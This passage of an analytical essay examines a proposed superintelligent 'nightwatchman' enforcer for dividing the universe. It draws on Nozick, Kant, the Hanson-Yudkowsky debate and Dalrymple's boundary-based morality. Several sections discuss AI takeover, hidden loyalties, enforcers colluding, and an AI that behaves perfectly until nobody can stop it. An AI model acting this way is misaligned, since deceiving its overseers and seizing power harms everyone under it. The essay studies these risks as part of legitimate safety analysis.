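If the benefit is twice the cost and *L* is 2.5 million years, *r* must be below about one in 3.6 million. Because *r* includes the chance that the deal ends for some unrelated reason, hardly anyone could trade on these terms. With a nightwatchman that inspects Andy's computers every year, *L* falls to one year, and even very impatient people can trade. Earl can trust the inspection because the nightwatchman in Andromeda follows the same rules as the one near him.

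However, enforcing this contract takes more judgment than guarding a border. The nightwatchman has to decide what counts as a copy of Earl, and whether the hedonium Earl produces feels pleasure. The parties could avoid this by writing contracts about things that are easier to measure, such as which program a computer runs.

Forethought is less sure about taxes, which it lists only as a possibility. Taxes could pay for scientific research, defence against aliens, or resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. For example, suppose a research project costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to each of 1,000 star systems. Together the systems would gain 900 units, but none would pay for the project alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. A tax of 0.1 units per system would fund it, but A and B would have to agree on which projects are worth funding.

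### Nozick's minimal state

The nightwatchman takes its name from the minimal state that the philosopher Robert Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). That state protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing more. Nozick thought people could found communities of almost any kind within it, as long as nobody forced others to join. The nightwatchman would give settlements similar freedom.

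Even a minimal state has to stay stronger than everyone it governs, because it could not protect anyone if private armies outgrew it. The enforcer needs so much power for the same reason, even though it has few duties. But Nozick would have rejected taxes for research, because he thought taxing people's earnings for purposes beyond protection was on a par with forced labour.

The two enforcers come about in different ways. Nozick started with people who have no government and hire private agencies to protect them. Sometimes the customers of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies fight. If one agency usually wins, the other's customers switch to it. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of protection. This system forbids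 the few people who never joined to enforce their own rights, and it becomes a minimal state when it protects them too as compensation. Nobody has to plan any of this, and Nozick argued that it could happen without violating anyone's rights.

A and B might end up with a common court in this way while they share a planet. But if agencies were spread across many stars, each would be strongest near its own base, so the same process would probably produce a separate state around every star. Those states would be free to race for empty territory or run dangerous experiments. So if a code is to hold across galaxies, someone has to design it before the settlers leave.

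But a designed enforcer lacks the justification that Nozick gave for his state. People born in Andromeda never hired their nightwatchman and cannot hire another. They also cannot move away from it, because every probe carries a copy. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, praised outer space as a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics", and the nightwatchman would prevent that escape. In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one participant suggested adding a right of exit to the scenario's bans on slavery and torture. People could then leave an oppressive settlement for a better one, though both would have the same enforcer.

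### What has to happen before the first launch

The plan works only if nobody launches an unguarded probe before the rules are ready. Forethought would like to delay expansion until people have thought carefully about the rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits. If everyone waits, they lose very little, because a century's delay puts settlers at most 100 light years behind where they would have been, which is 0.004 per cent of the distance to Andromeda. But a party that leaves while the others wait could claim whatever it reaches first.

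So someone has to control every launch site before the first nightwatchman is launched. Neyman's enforcer could do this, since one of its duties would be to stop countries from claiming space too early. If Singapore bought a large part of the universe from other countries and sent probes to settle it, the enforcer would stop the probes. The AI systems in *AI 2040* are another candidate. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they take final control of weapons such as nuclear missiles in about 2040, while human governments continue to decide policy. Systems that can refuse to launch a missile could presumably also refuse to launch a probe. With either arrangement, A and B would need a shared enforcer on Earth before they could send one to other star systems.

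One reader of the nightwatchman proposal suggested using the delay to test the rules. People would get ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more, for about seven rounds within the Solar System, instead of receiving a share of the universe at once. This seems sensible because messages within the Solar System take only hours, so people could still correct a bad rule.

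The first nightwatchman must also be trustworthy, since all the others are copies of it. Neyman describes how rival powers might check this. They would sign a document setting out the enforcer's duties, then watch its training closely enough to be sure that it learned to follow the document and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. He thinks about half this much assurance is a realistic hope. If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. This arrangement doesn't determine what happens when the two systems disagree, and a distant settlement would have nobody else to decide.

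Half as much assurance may be enough for a peacekeeper on Earth that the major powers can still amend or retire, but it is much too little for a nightwatchman that will be stronger than everyone else in every settlement. Forethought accepts this and says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

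## The case against giving any agent this power

Some critics would reject an enforcer even if its builders promised to limit it to a few duties. An agent that nobody can defeat can enforce whatever rules it likes, and the people under it could not stop it from adding more. These critics accept that independent powers will fight and waste resources, but they think people can recover from most wars and might never recover from a bad enforcer.

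### Whether building an enforcer starts a war

The prospect of an enforcer could cause conflict before the enforcer exists. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two men argued about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson described a total war as a conflict in which you believe that the other side wants complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that anything they gain you lose. If you believe this, you stop cooperating, tolerate little dissent or luxury, and put everything into growing and fighting. Hanson thought such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. It can begin without any fighting, since the best strategy may be to build up quietly and strike only at the end.

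Hanson then applied this to Yudkowsky's plans, writing that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". He saw little difference between a winner who shoots the losers and one who just lets them starve.

Yudkowsky answered that he had not stabbed anyone, that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and that he liked both dissent and luxury. Another reader added that surrender is acceptable if the AI treats its builders and everyone else alike, because it then doesn't matter which side you were on.

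That reply works for a shared enforcer, which would protect B's border as firmly as A's, but only if B believes it would. In the earlier example, B could accept at most a 10 per cent chance that the enforcer would leave it with nothing, so B should attack if it thinks there is a greater chance that A has secretly made the enforcer loyal to A. Governments that have spied on each other for decades could easily be that suspicious.

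Hanson worried most about projects that announce a takeover they can't carry out. He compared them to a person who makes clear that he intends to step on an ant but badly underestimates how the ant can retaliate. If new AIs can't easily take over the world, people who say theirs will may start a serious conflict for nothing.

Yudkowsky blamed the technology more than the way people talk about it. He accepted that fear of a total war could be self-fulfilling if rivals would stay level by sharing their discoveries but not by hoarding them. But he thought AI progress involves sudden jumps, so one party will at some point be able to take over however much everyone has shared. Hanson said that if this were true, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He also agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, and he mainly feared the war it might take to create one. Hanson's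 objection is therefore strong against an enforcer that A builds alone, but much weaker against one that A and B design together, provided they include everyone who could fight back.

### Many powers or one

A reader called Chris objected to the singleton itself. Chris thought that whoever controlled it would be subject to the nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If a group controlled it, its members would fight over the controls. Chris had little confidence in voting as a solution, because democracies can also make disastrous decisions. Somebody would also have to write the first constitution, and that person would have to be as good as George Washington and turn down the chance to be king.

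Chris preferred contending powers and "lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton secure enough to keep hackers out. Chris expected a tyrant to seize control of the singleton eventually, and saw little hope of freedom after that. If there were many powers, Chris thought, freedom would at least have a chance of returning from time to time.

This argument depends more on how long tyranny lasts than on how often it begins. Suppose that in a world of many powers, a free region has a 10 per cent chance per century of falling under a tyrant, and an oppressed region has a 20 per cent chance per century of becoming free. In the long run, each region spends a third of its time under tyranny. Now suppose that a tyrant has only a 0.1 per cent chance per century of capturing an enforcer, but that nobody can take it back. The chance that a tyrant has captured it reaches a third after about 40,000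 years and exceeds 99.9 per cent after a million years.

Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), also preferred separate states to a universal monarchy formed when one power absorbs the rest. He held this view even though he agreed with Hobbes that independent states live in a condition of war even when they are not fighting. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seeds of good and then collapse into anarchy. He called despotism the graveyard of freedom and hoped instead for peace through lively competition between balanced forces.

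Kant recommended a league of free states that would protect its members' freedom without ruling them. In theory, he wrote, states should give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a world republic. Because states refuse to do this, he offered the league as a substitute, under which war may always break out again. Kant therefore only partly supports the critics. He warned about one state outgrowing and absorbing the others, whereas a common power that A and B set up by consent is closer to what he thought right in theory.

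Kant expected a universal despotism to collapse because its laws would weaken with distance. A nightwatchman with a copy in every settlement removes that weakness. This lets the proposal work across galaxies, but it should also worry supporters, because if the enforcer became a despot, its rule would not collapse by itself.

### An AI that power does not corrupt

Yudkowsky replied to Chris that Acton's remark is about humans. People may have evolved to abuse power because ancestors who abused it left more descendants, but nobody has to put this tendency into an AI, and Yudkowsky said that leaving it out is very easy.

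If he is right, Chris's argument is much weaker, because it assumes the danger returns every century. An AI that feels no temptation may be no more dangerous in its millionth year than in its first. Suppose an enforcer has a 1 per cent chance of having the wrong aims when it is switched on, and its aims never change. The chance of tyranny is then still 1 per cent after a million years, which is much better than spending a third of the time under tyrants.

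But the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher. Yudkowsky himself said that it is not simple to trust the humans who set up the AI, or to work out how to create a friendly one. The problem with Chris's founder therefore applies to the head of the design team too. A designer who wants to rule through the enforcer needs to succeed only once, whereas a human ruler has to resist temptation every day.

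An AI can also seize power without anything like human corruption. In the same debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gains 10 units of whatever it values by trading with people and 1,000 by taking over the universe. It takes over to get more of what it values, even if it has no love of power. Such an AI would have a good reason to behave perfectly until it was in charge, so its builders might watch it keep the peace for years and learn very little about what it would do once nobody could stop it.

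One reader suggested that if nobody can build a friendly AI, that might be reason enough to oppose a singleton, because even a bleak life among competing colonists is better than being killed by an AI with a worthless goal, such as turning everything into paperclips. The choice between many powers and one therefore depends partly on how well engineers can control an AI's aims. Competing powers would not be safe either if their AIs had the wrong aims, but people might survive if some of those AIs had the right ones.

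### Rules that are too hard or too easy to change

Even an enforcer with exactly the aims its designers intended could be a disaster if those aims were wrong. It could lock in their mistake, so that later generations could not in practice undo it. In 1795, when Kant's essay was published, the law in much of the United States and in Britain's Caribbean colonies treated enslaved people as property. An unbeatable enforcer built then to protect property would have returned everyone who escaped, and it might still be doing so. Kant condemned the slavery of the sugar islands in the same essay, but his argument would not have changed an enforcer with a fixed code. Forethought considers it fortunate that no government has ever had the power to fix its laws indefinitely.

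If rules are easy to change, someone can capture them. Yudkowsky mentioned a possible galactic operating system that an 80 per cent majority could control. If A's population grows to nine times the size of B's, A's people have 90 per cent of the votes and can abolish B's half without any of B's votes. If minds can run on computers, A could also create more voters by copying minds. The treaty could require both blocs to agree to any change, but then either bloc could keep a harmful rule that benefited it.

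It should be hard both to extend the enforcer's powers and to reduce them. Adding prohibitions can lead to tyranny. If removing them were easier, someone who wanted to conquer B would repeal the ban on conquest, which could lead to war.

Kant's distinction between republics and despotisms suggests a partial safeguard. He called a government despotic if it both makes and carries out the laws, and republican if it separates these powers. Some body other than the enforcer should therefore decide on amendments. This is practical in the Solar System, but an enforcer in Andromeda would have to interpret its own rules for millions of years between messages, and it could change much of their effect by how it interpreted them.

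Having no enforcer also has a downside. Carl, who argued with Russell about neighbours with lasers, pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back a wave of colonists. People who are unsure what is right might therefore prefer a singleton, because it keeps more options open. This is a good argument against hurrying into space without rules, but a weaker one for any particular enforcer, because the enforcer can be dissolved only if it agrees.

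Forethought similarly defends its plan by arguing that the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe, since other plans would fill the universe with one kind of thing or let a very wise AI make every important decision. The careful reflection it wants before launch would prevent some mistakes, but others could still go unnoticed for centuries.

### One design or many

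If every settlement has the same enforcer, a single bug could put them all under the power of a faulty machine. Different designs would be unlikely to share the bug, but using more designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Forethought recognises this trade-off but does not quantify it.

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The builders can use one design everywhere, or ten independent designs, each in a tenth of the settlements.

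| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every enforcer is flawed | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Chance that at least one design is flawed | 1% | 9.6% |
| Average share of settlements with a flawed enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing everything if failures stay local | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Chance of losing everything if any failure spreads | 1% | 9.6% |

On average, the same number of settlements have a flawed enforcer whether they all use one design or split among ten. If failures stay local, ten designs are clearly better, because a single flaw can't ruin every settlement. But if any one failure ruins everyone, ten designs are nearly ten times as dangerous as one.

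The truth may lie in between. Let *s* be the chance that a flawed design goes on to ruin the settlements that it does not guard. With ten designs, the chance of losing everything is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.01*s*)<sup>10</sup>,

which is close to 0.1*s*. With one design it is 0.01. Ten designs are therefore safer if *s* is below about 10 per cent, and one design is safer if *s* is higher. With *n* designs, the dividing line is at roughly 1/*n*.

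How far a failure spreads depends on the kind of failure. If an enforcer starts to oppress the people it guards, the harm may stay in its own settlements, because the other nine tenths have working enforcers and are protected by distance. If an enforcer fails to stop someone from setting off false vacuum decay, the harm spreads at the speed of light. People should therefore want many enforcer designs if they mainly fear tyranny, but a single design if they mainly fear a physical catastrophe.

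The ten designs would not be completely independent either, because they would all enforce the same code. Suppose that half of the 1 per cent risk comes from mistakes in the code and half from the way each team builds its machine. Using ten designs would then reduce the chance that they all fail only to about 0.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one fails would still be about 5 per cent.

It might be better to put three designs in every settlement, with any two able to overpower the third. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03 per cent. The rule for launching probes could be stricter and require all three to approve. An unguarded probe would then escape only if all three were flawed, a one-in-a-million chance. There is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one is flawed and might block harmless launches, but that would waste territory without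 destroying anything. The main danger is that the three might collude against the people they guard.

### Safeguards that depend on the enforcer

The nightwatchman would have the power to do much more than its narrow remit allows. That remit is the most obvious safeguard, but it limits only what the nightwatchman is supposed to do.

Surveillance could also be narrow. Forethought says nobody should trust a present-day government with such a system, because technology that finds terrorists can also find political dissidents. It hopes for "structured transparency", in which a system examines everything but reveals only violations of the code. Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 10 billion settlements include 10,000 offenders, and the system wrongly reports one innocent settlement in a thousand. It would report about 10 million innocent settlements, and only about one report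 in a thousand would be correct. The system would also hold all the information it withheld from others. Forethought concedes that some people's ideas of freedom or privacy may rule out living under it.

The third safeguard is the switch-off date. The expansion of the universe should carry most groups of galaxies out of one another's reach within roughly 150 billion years, while the smallest stars can shine for about 10 trillion years. If the population stayed the same, only about 1.5 per cent of all lives would be lived under surveillance. This is a strong reply to someone who objects to surveillance as such, although surveillance lasting 150 billion years would feel permanent to anyone living under it.

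All these safeguards work only if the enforcer respects them. An enforcer with the wrong aims could exceed its remit, misuse what it sees and refuse to switch off. For this reason, Forethought supports a shared enforcer only with strong guarantees.

### How close the guarantees are

The best guarantee would be a computer-checked mathematical proof. In late 2026, such proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to get. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's project with Theorem, a company that specialises in these methods. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Work like this used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*,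 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, through which testers normally feed a library large amounts of random data. For any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds if the real computer behaves like the proof's model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

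Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification (the precise statement of what the program should do). They think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but does not feel confident in a system just because it has been verified, since verified systems can still have bugs.

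It is fairly easy to specify that a program must not crash, but much harder to specify that an enforcer must never help A take B's half, because someone would have to define "help" and "take" for every situation that could arise in a galaxy. The enforcer would probably also be a trained model, made by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings until the outputs score well. Engineers could prove that the software running the model does its arithmetic correctly, but that proof would hold whether the model's goal was to keep the partition or to end it. Nobody has a comparable proof about the goals of a large trained model.

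Proofs could still help with the parts of an enforcer that are ordinary software, by showing that the enforcer copies itself without errors and rejects any rule change that lacks the right signatures. This would reduce the danger Chris feared, that someone would seize the controls centuries later, but it would not help if the enforcer had the wrong aims from the start.

To check the AI's aims, builders would have to rely mostly on tests and on imperfect ways of looking inside the model. About 300 independent tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a trillion times would take about three trillion such tests. The tests would also have to resemble the real situation, and nobody can safely give an AI unbeatable control of a star system to test whether it would give up that control.

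By its own standard, Forethought should therefore oppose launching a nightwatchman built with the methods of late 2026. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, and the recent progress with ordinary software makes that somewhat more plausible. But faster proofs will not be enough, because someone would first have to write down what the enforcer must prevent, precisely enough for a computer to check, and each item added to that list increases the risk of a mistake.

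## How short the enforcer's list of aims can be

The shortest list that could protect B's half has three prohibitions: no attacks on another share, no arms build-up and no theft. All three govern relations between shares, so if the list could stop there, A and B could agree on it without discussing religion, animals or how to bring up children. But Forethought warns that if the enforcer's code is too minimal, rogue actors will find ways around it. A few awkward cases show how much A and B might have to add.

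### Lasers and reckless experiments

Suppose A builds an enormous laser to push cargo ships between its settlements. The laser could also burn B's settlements. If the enforcer defines a weapon by what a machine could do, it must restrict most heavy industry, because any engine that can send a ship to another star can also send a projectile. If it defines a weapon by what the owner intends to do with it, it has to know what A's government intends, and that may change once the laser is running.

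An enforcer that is stronger than everyone else may not need to classify the laser. It can add up what the holders could do with all their machines, and step in when the total gets too close to its own strength. Say the enforcer has 100 units of strength and allows the holders 50 between them. If A has 20 units, B has 15 and each laser adds 10, A may build one laser but must wait for the enforcer to grow before building a second.

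This replaces a judgement about intentions with a measurement, but it adds a clause to the list. Nobody can measure A's strength without inspecting its factories and computers, so people who value privacy will object. The faster-growing bloc will object too, because the limit will hold it back most. The limit also doesn't help B if the laser can destroy a city before the enforcer reacts, so such machines may need separate rules about where they are placed and aimed.

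An experiment that might set off false vacuum decay breaks none of the three prohibitions, so A and B also need a clause against disasters that spread across borders. Hardly anyone would oppose this clause in principle, but agreeing on how much risk to allow might take a long time. A limit of zero would forbid any experiment whose outcome is uncertain.

### Victims inside a share

The captive minds that Yudkowsky worried about in 2008 are a much harder case. In his example, a mind descended from a serial killer owns a star, uses its energy to run a septillion (10<sup>24</sup>) captives, and fights off all rescuers. The three prohibitions would require the enforcer to protect the owner, because a rescue by a fleet from a neighbouring share would be a forbidden attack.

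The obvious clause to add is a ban on torture and slavery, which the AI Futures Project includes in *AI 2040*. In the supplement on space, the project concedes that advanced AI may have to think hard about exactly what the ban covers. One open question is what makes an experience bad for whoever has it.

The enforcer also has to know which computations are minds. People who think software can't feel anything will see the clause as a pointless ban on running certain programs, while those who think insects can suffer will find it far too weak if it protects only humanlike minds. If the clause covers animals, few of today's governments could sign it without changing what their people eat. According to Forethought, factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals.

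The nightwatchman proposal avoids some of this by forbidding only astronomical amounts of suffering. Governments could sign that more easily, but a limit of a billion victims would not protect the captives of an owner who stops at 999 million, and ten owners could each stay just below the limit.

The enforcer can't rely on victims to complain either. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. People who value freedom for its own sake will want the enforcer to stop this, though people who judge a life by how it feels may see nothing wrong with it.

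If victims could leave, the enforcer might only have to protect their ability to do so, without judging how well anyone lives.

### How UniGov's duties grew

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is a thought experiment about a society built on this idea. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes its own charter. Conservatives can ban films they consider unwholesome, libertarians can abolish business regulation, and dieters can ban open boxes of doughnuts.

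Alexander was trying to solve a problem with the principle that people may do anything that harms no one else. Read strictly, the principle lets the government act only against violence and theft, and he thought hardly anyone would accept so little. Read loosely, it also lets the government act against indirect harms such as tobacco advertising, but then every group can describe whatever it dislikes as a harm and try to ban it. In the archipelago, each colony can be as strict or as loose as it likes about what counts as harm, so the common government should need only a short list of aims.

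That government, UniGov, starts with one job, which is to defeat any colony that invades another. Alexander then adds to it.

| UniGov's new duty | Why Alexander adds it |
|---|---|
| Stopping harmful side effects | One colony's carbon emissions could destroy others without an invasion |
| Blocking unwanted information | Outside broadcasts or imported televisions could ruin a way of life that a colony chose |
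| Protecting the right to leave | A daughter born in a conservative Christian colony may turn out to be an atheist and a lesbian |
| Regulating how colonies raise children | A child may be too young to know that leaving is possible, or may have learned that it is wicked |
| Taxing some people who move | Parents could use one colony's expensive schools and then leave to avoid paying for them |

Several of these additions fix problems with earlier ones. The right to leave means little to children who have never heard of it, so UniGov sends a teacher to every colony to describe the other colonies. People could also use the right to leave to escape their tax bills, so UniGov taxes them after they move. Some of the duties conflict. For example, a colony may refuse all outside information, but it must admit UniGov's teacher.

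Alexander still thinks UniGov does very little. He calls it a perfect night-watchman state, apart from its rules on children and taxes. These are large exceptions. UniGov promises children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but the conservative Christians and the atheists left for separate islands because they disagree about what counts as such a view.

Critics of the essay point out that Alexander doesn't explain who would join UniGov's army, who would control it or who would choose what UniGov's teachers say. He also gives the colonists no vote in the government they pay taxes to. On this reading, UniGov makes the most important decisions, and the freedom of the islands is partly an illusion. This seems to be the main weakness of the essay, and it also applies to a partition. If A and B add a school curriculum to the enforcer's list, they have to agree on the curriculum.

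Some critics also object that an empty archipelago is too unlike the real world for us to learn anything about politics from it. That objection is weaker here, because most of what A and B want to divide is empty.

Alexander himself doubts that exit rights achieve much. Americans can move to Canada fairly easily, and many prefer its policies, but almost none go, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families. Distance would make leaving harder in space. Someone travelling to a star 50 light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would age only about seven years, but just over 50 years would pass at home, so they may never see their parents again.

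Digital minds could travel much more easily as data, but an owner could keep a captive copy of a mind that leaves. A right of exit for digital minds must therefore free every copy, and the enforcer must be able to find them all. Even then, the right doesn't help a mind designed never to want to leave. So exit rights can replace some judgements about how people live, but they don't protect the victims in Yudkowsky's example unless the enforcer also controls how owners create and copy minds.

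### Claiming more by copying yourself

Copying can also change people's shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes giving out space in stages, and one reader objected that people could clone themselves before each stage. If 10 billion people have equal claims and one of them makes 10 billion copies, each with the same claim, the copies will get half of everything.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests counting all of someone's clones as one entity. That is reasonable when the copies are made, but after a thousand years they may have little in common. If the enforcer still counts them as one, it denies most of them a claim of their own. But if it counts them separately, anyone can gain resources by copying themselves and waiting.

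A and B could avoid this by fixing each bloc's half permanently, so that A's copies must share what A already owns. The clause is easy to enforce, but it may leave A's descendants poor. Someone who owns a billion stars and doubles the number of their copies every year will have more copies than stars within 30 years. People who think everyone has an equal claim to the universe would object to a rule that gives these copies almost nothing because of a decision their ancestor made.

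### Threats that break no other rule

A ban on war changes what happens when negotiations fail. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that war is currently the last resort, and that much would depend on what replaces it. The new last resort could be whatever legal act the other side hates most.

Neyman gives the example of the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. He wants his enforcer to prevent such extortion. In Forethought's example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over some of his resources.

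Such threats could matter enormously if anyone carries them out. Suppose that, by B's values, using resources for something terrible does 100 times as much harm as using them well could do good. If A uses 1 per cent of the universe to carry out a threat, B will think the harm outweighs everything good in the other 99 per cent.

It is difficult to ban threats without also banning honest bargains. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than they would have been if the proposer had no hope of being paid. If Bob accuses Alice of threatening to farm animals unless he pays her, she can reply that she was going to farm them anyway and is offering to stop for a price. If that is true, refusing leaves Bob no worse off, and the deal is a moral trade that the enforcer should allow. The enforcer therefore has to know what Alice would have done if Bob didn't exist. Reading her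 AI's plans might help, but she could also have cultivated a taste for meat so that Bob would pay her to stop farming.

If A and B banned everything that another party hates, whatever the motive, each party could restrict the others by hating more things. Muslims and cartoonists would then be back in the dispute that separate shares were supposed to end. Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats and also be stable and acceptable to everyone.

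### Giving up a share voluntarily

Suppose A's superintelligence is so persuasive that B's people sign away their half, though A has used no force and perhaps told no lies. A reader of Neyman's proposal worried about a related case, in which one country orders a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture. The enforcer could forbid such influence, but it would need to distinguish illegitimate influence from ordinary argument. The same reader feared that a slightly mistaken definition could lock in a bad result.

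UniGov's solution is to let each community decide how much outside information to accept. B's government could use this rule to protect its people, but could also use it to keep them ignorant.

People may make permanent commitments without an outsider persuading them. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested that believers might tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever, and that the practice would spread as believers competed to prove their devotion. Another proposed banning permanent commitments unless people have some idea of what they are giving up, and thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define than the bans on slavery and torture that the AI Futures Project included.

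Forbidding owners to transfer their shares at all would be much simpler. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* recommends this, along with bans on thousand-year leases and on loans secured against a share. It notes that many countries ban organ sales, and that Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. It also notes that after the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

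The enforcer could apply this clause by checking a register of owners, without judging anyone's arguments. However, the clause prevents many exchanges that would benefit both sides, such as one party trading distant galaxies for a few closer stars. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who has fallen under A's influence can keep their galaxy and use it exactly as A wants.

### A few clauses or a whole morality

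Defenders of a thin target can accept most of these additions and still call the list short. The list doesn't settle whether there is a god, whether a galaxy full of bliss is better than a galaxy full of monasteries, or how anyone should live. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* compared this to religious toleration. People used to fight wars over religion, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals.

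*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog essay that discusses UniGov, gives a further reason to keep the list short. It credits the International Atomic Energy Agency's partial success to its narrow job of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. If activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the essay argues, the agency would lose its credibility, and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. Similarly, a clause against cruelty to animals could drive away a party whose cooperation is needed to prevent war. The essay goes too far in describing UniGov as an agency that only protects the right to leave, since Alexander gave it several other jobs, but adding clauses does risk driving parties away.

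Critics reply that A and B could agree on every word of the list and still go to war over what "person" means. Suppose B deletes a stored copy of one of its citizens. If the copy is a person, B has committed murder and the enforcer should have stopped it. If the copy is only a file, an enforcer that intervenes is attacking B. The definitions of "harm" and "threat" cause similar disputes.

A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* argued against settling for a short list, because a superintelligence wise enough to define torture and slavery could probably answer most other moral questions with a little more time. The delegates could therefore ask it what an ideal civilisation looks like before they negotiate over space. The scenario's team replied that AIs might be able to solve nearly all these problems and that people should use them to do so, but agreed that making AIs this good at philosophy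 may be very difficult. If it is too difficult, even the short list will contain terms that nobody can define well.

How serious this is depends on whom a clause protects. Law often draws arbitrary lines, such as treating people as adults at 18, without settling what maturity is. A and B can do the same with limits on industry or rules about copying. Neither has to think the line is correct, because each can bargain for a better one or ask for something in return. The captives inside a share can't bargain. If A and B accept too narrow a definition of "person" to get a deal, they may leave a septillion victims unprotected. So the critics seem mostly right about the clauses that protect others, though mostly wrong about those that protect A and B from each other.

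### Whether engineers could build a short list into an AI

Even if A and B have few disagreements, engineers still have to make an AI pursue the aims on the list. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, thinks this should be easier than making it pursue all human values. *Safety First*, a summary of his view, calls this idea the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.

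Under the hypothesis, people can find a set of measurable features of how the world develops over a limited period, each with a value of zero or less. Zero means that nothing has gone wrong on that measure. If all the values are close to zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to survive. Keeping them there must also be feasible with technology that science can provide. *Safety First* gives Dalrymple's analogy with hearing: you can protect your ears at a concert without understanding music, as long as you keep the volume below 80 decibels.

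Dalrymple hoped to find these features in AI researcher Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries between agents. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. Game theory usually describes players by their options and preferences, and has no general way to mark what belongs to a player, as a membrane does for a cell. Critch thinks adding boundaries might help explain how rational agents deal with one another. For instance, a theory of bargaining has to specify what happens if the parties don't agree, and a natural default is that each leaves the other alone.

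Dalrymple wanted to define boundaries using Markov blankets, an idea from statistics. Let *I* be the state of everything inside a person, *O* the state of everything outside, and *S* the state of the skin and senses. *S* is a Markov blanket if

P(*I* | *S*, *O*) = P(*I* | *S*).

Once you know the state of the blanket, here a person's skin and senses, you can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside world. Someone who talks to you affects you through your ears and leaves the blanket intact. A bullet breaks it and lets the outside world act on your organs directly. An enforcer could look for such breaks without a theory of the good life.

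*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, which collects Dalrymple's remarks, explains that this approach could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer. Cancer grows inside the boundary, so an AI would have to cross it to treat the disease. That limit is useful in an enforcer meant to leave most of life alone. But surgeons cross boundaries too, so the enforcer needs a rule about consent. Persuasion comes in through the eyes and ears, so even the most manipulative message might count as harmless. Bacteria also have membranes, and the mathematics doesn't identify whose boundaries matter.

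Dalrymple went as far as proposing a goal for what he called a night-watchman singleton. According to *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, the enforcer should look at the worst-off citizen. In symbols, its utility is

*U* = min<sub>*i*</sub> min(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *v*<sub>*i*</sub> measures violations of citizen *i*'s boundaries and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how far that citizen falls short of a basic supply of natural resources. Both are zero at best.

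This target is very short, but it contains moral choices. It guarantees everyone a minimum of resources, which goes beyond prohibiting harm, and it gives people who copy themselves a claim on their neighbours. Counting only the worst violation also has strange effects. If one citizen has suffered an irreparable violation of −5, the enforcer gains nothing by protecting anyone else from a violation of −4. Adding up the violations would fix this, but then the enforcer would inflict a violation of −3 on one person to spare two others −2 each. Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning in 1974, arguing that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. The compiler of Dalrymple's remarks also disagrees with telling an AI to minimise violations.

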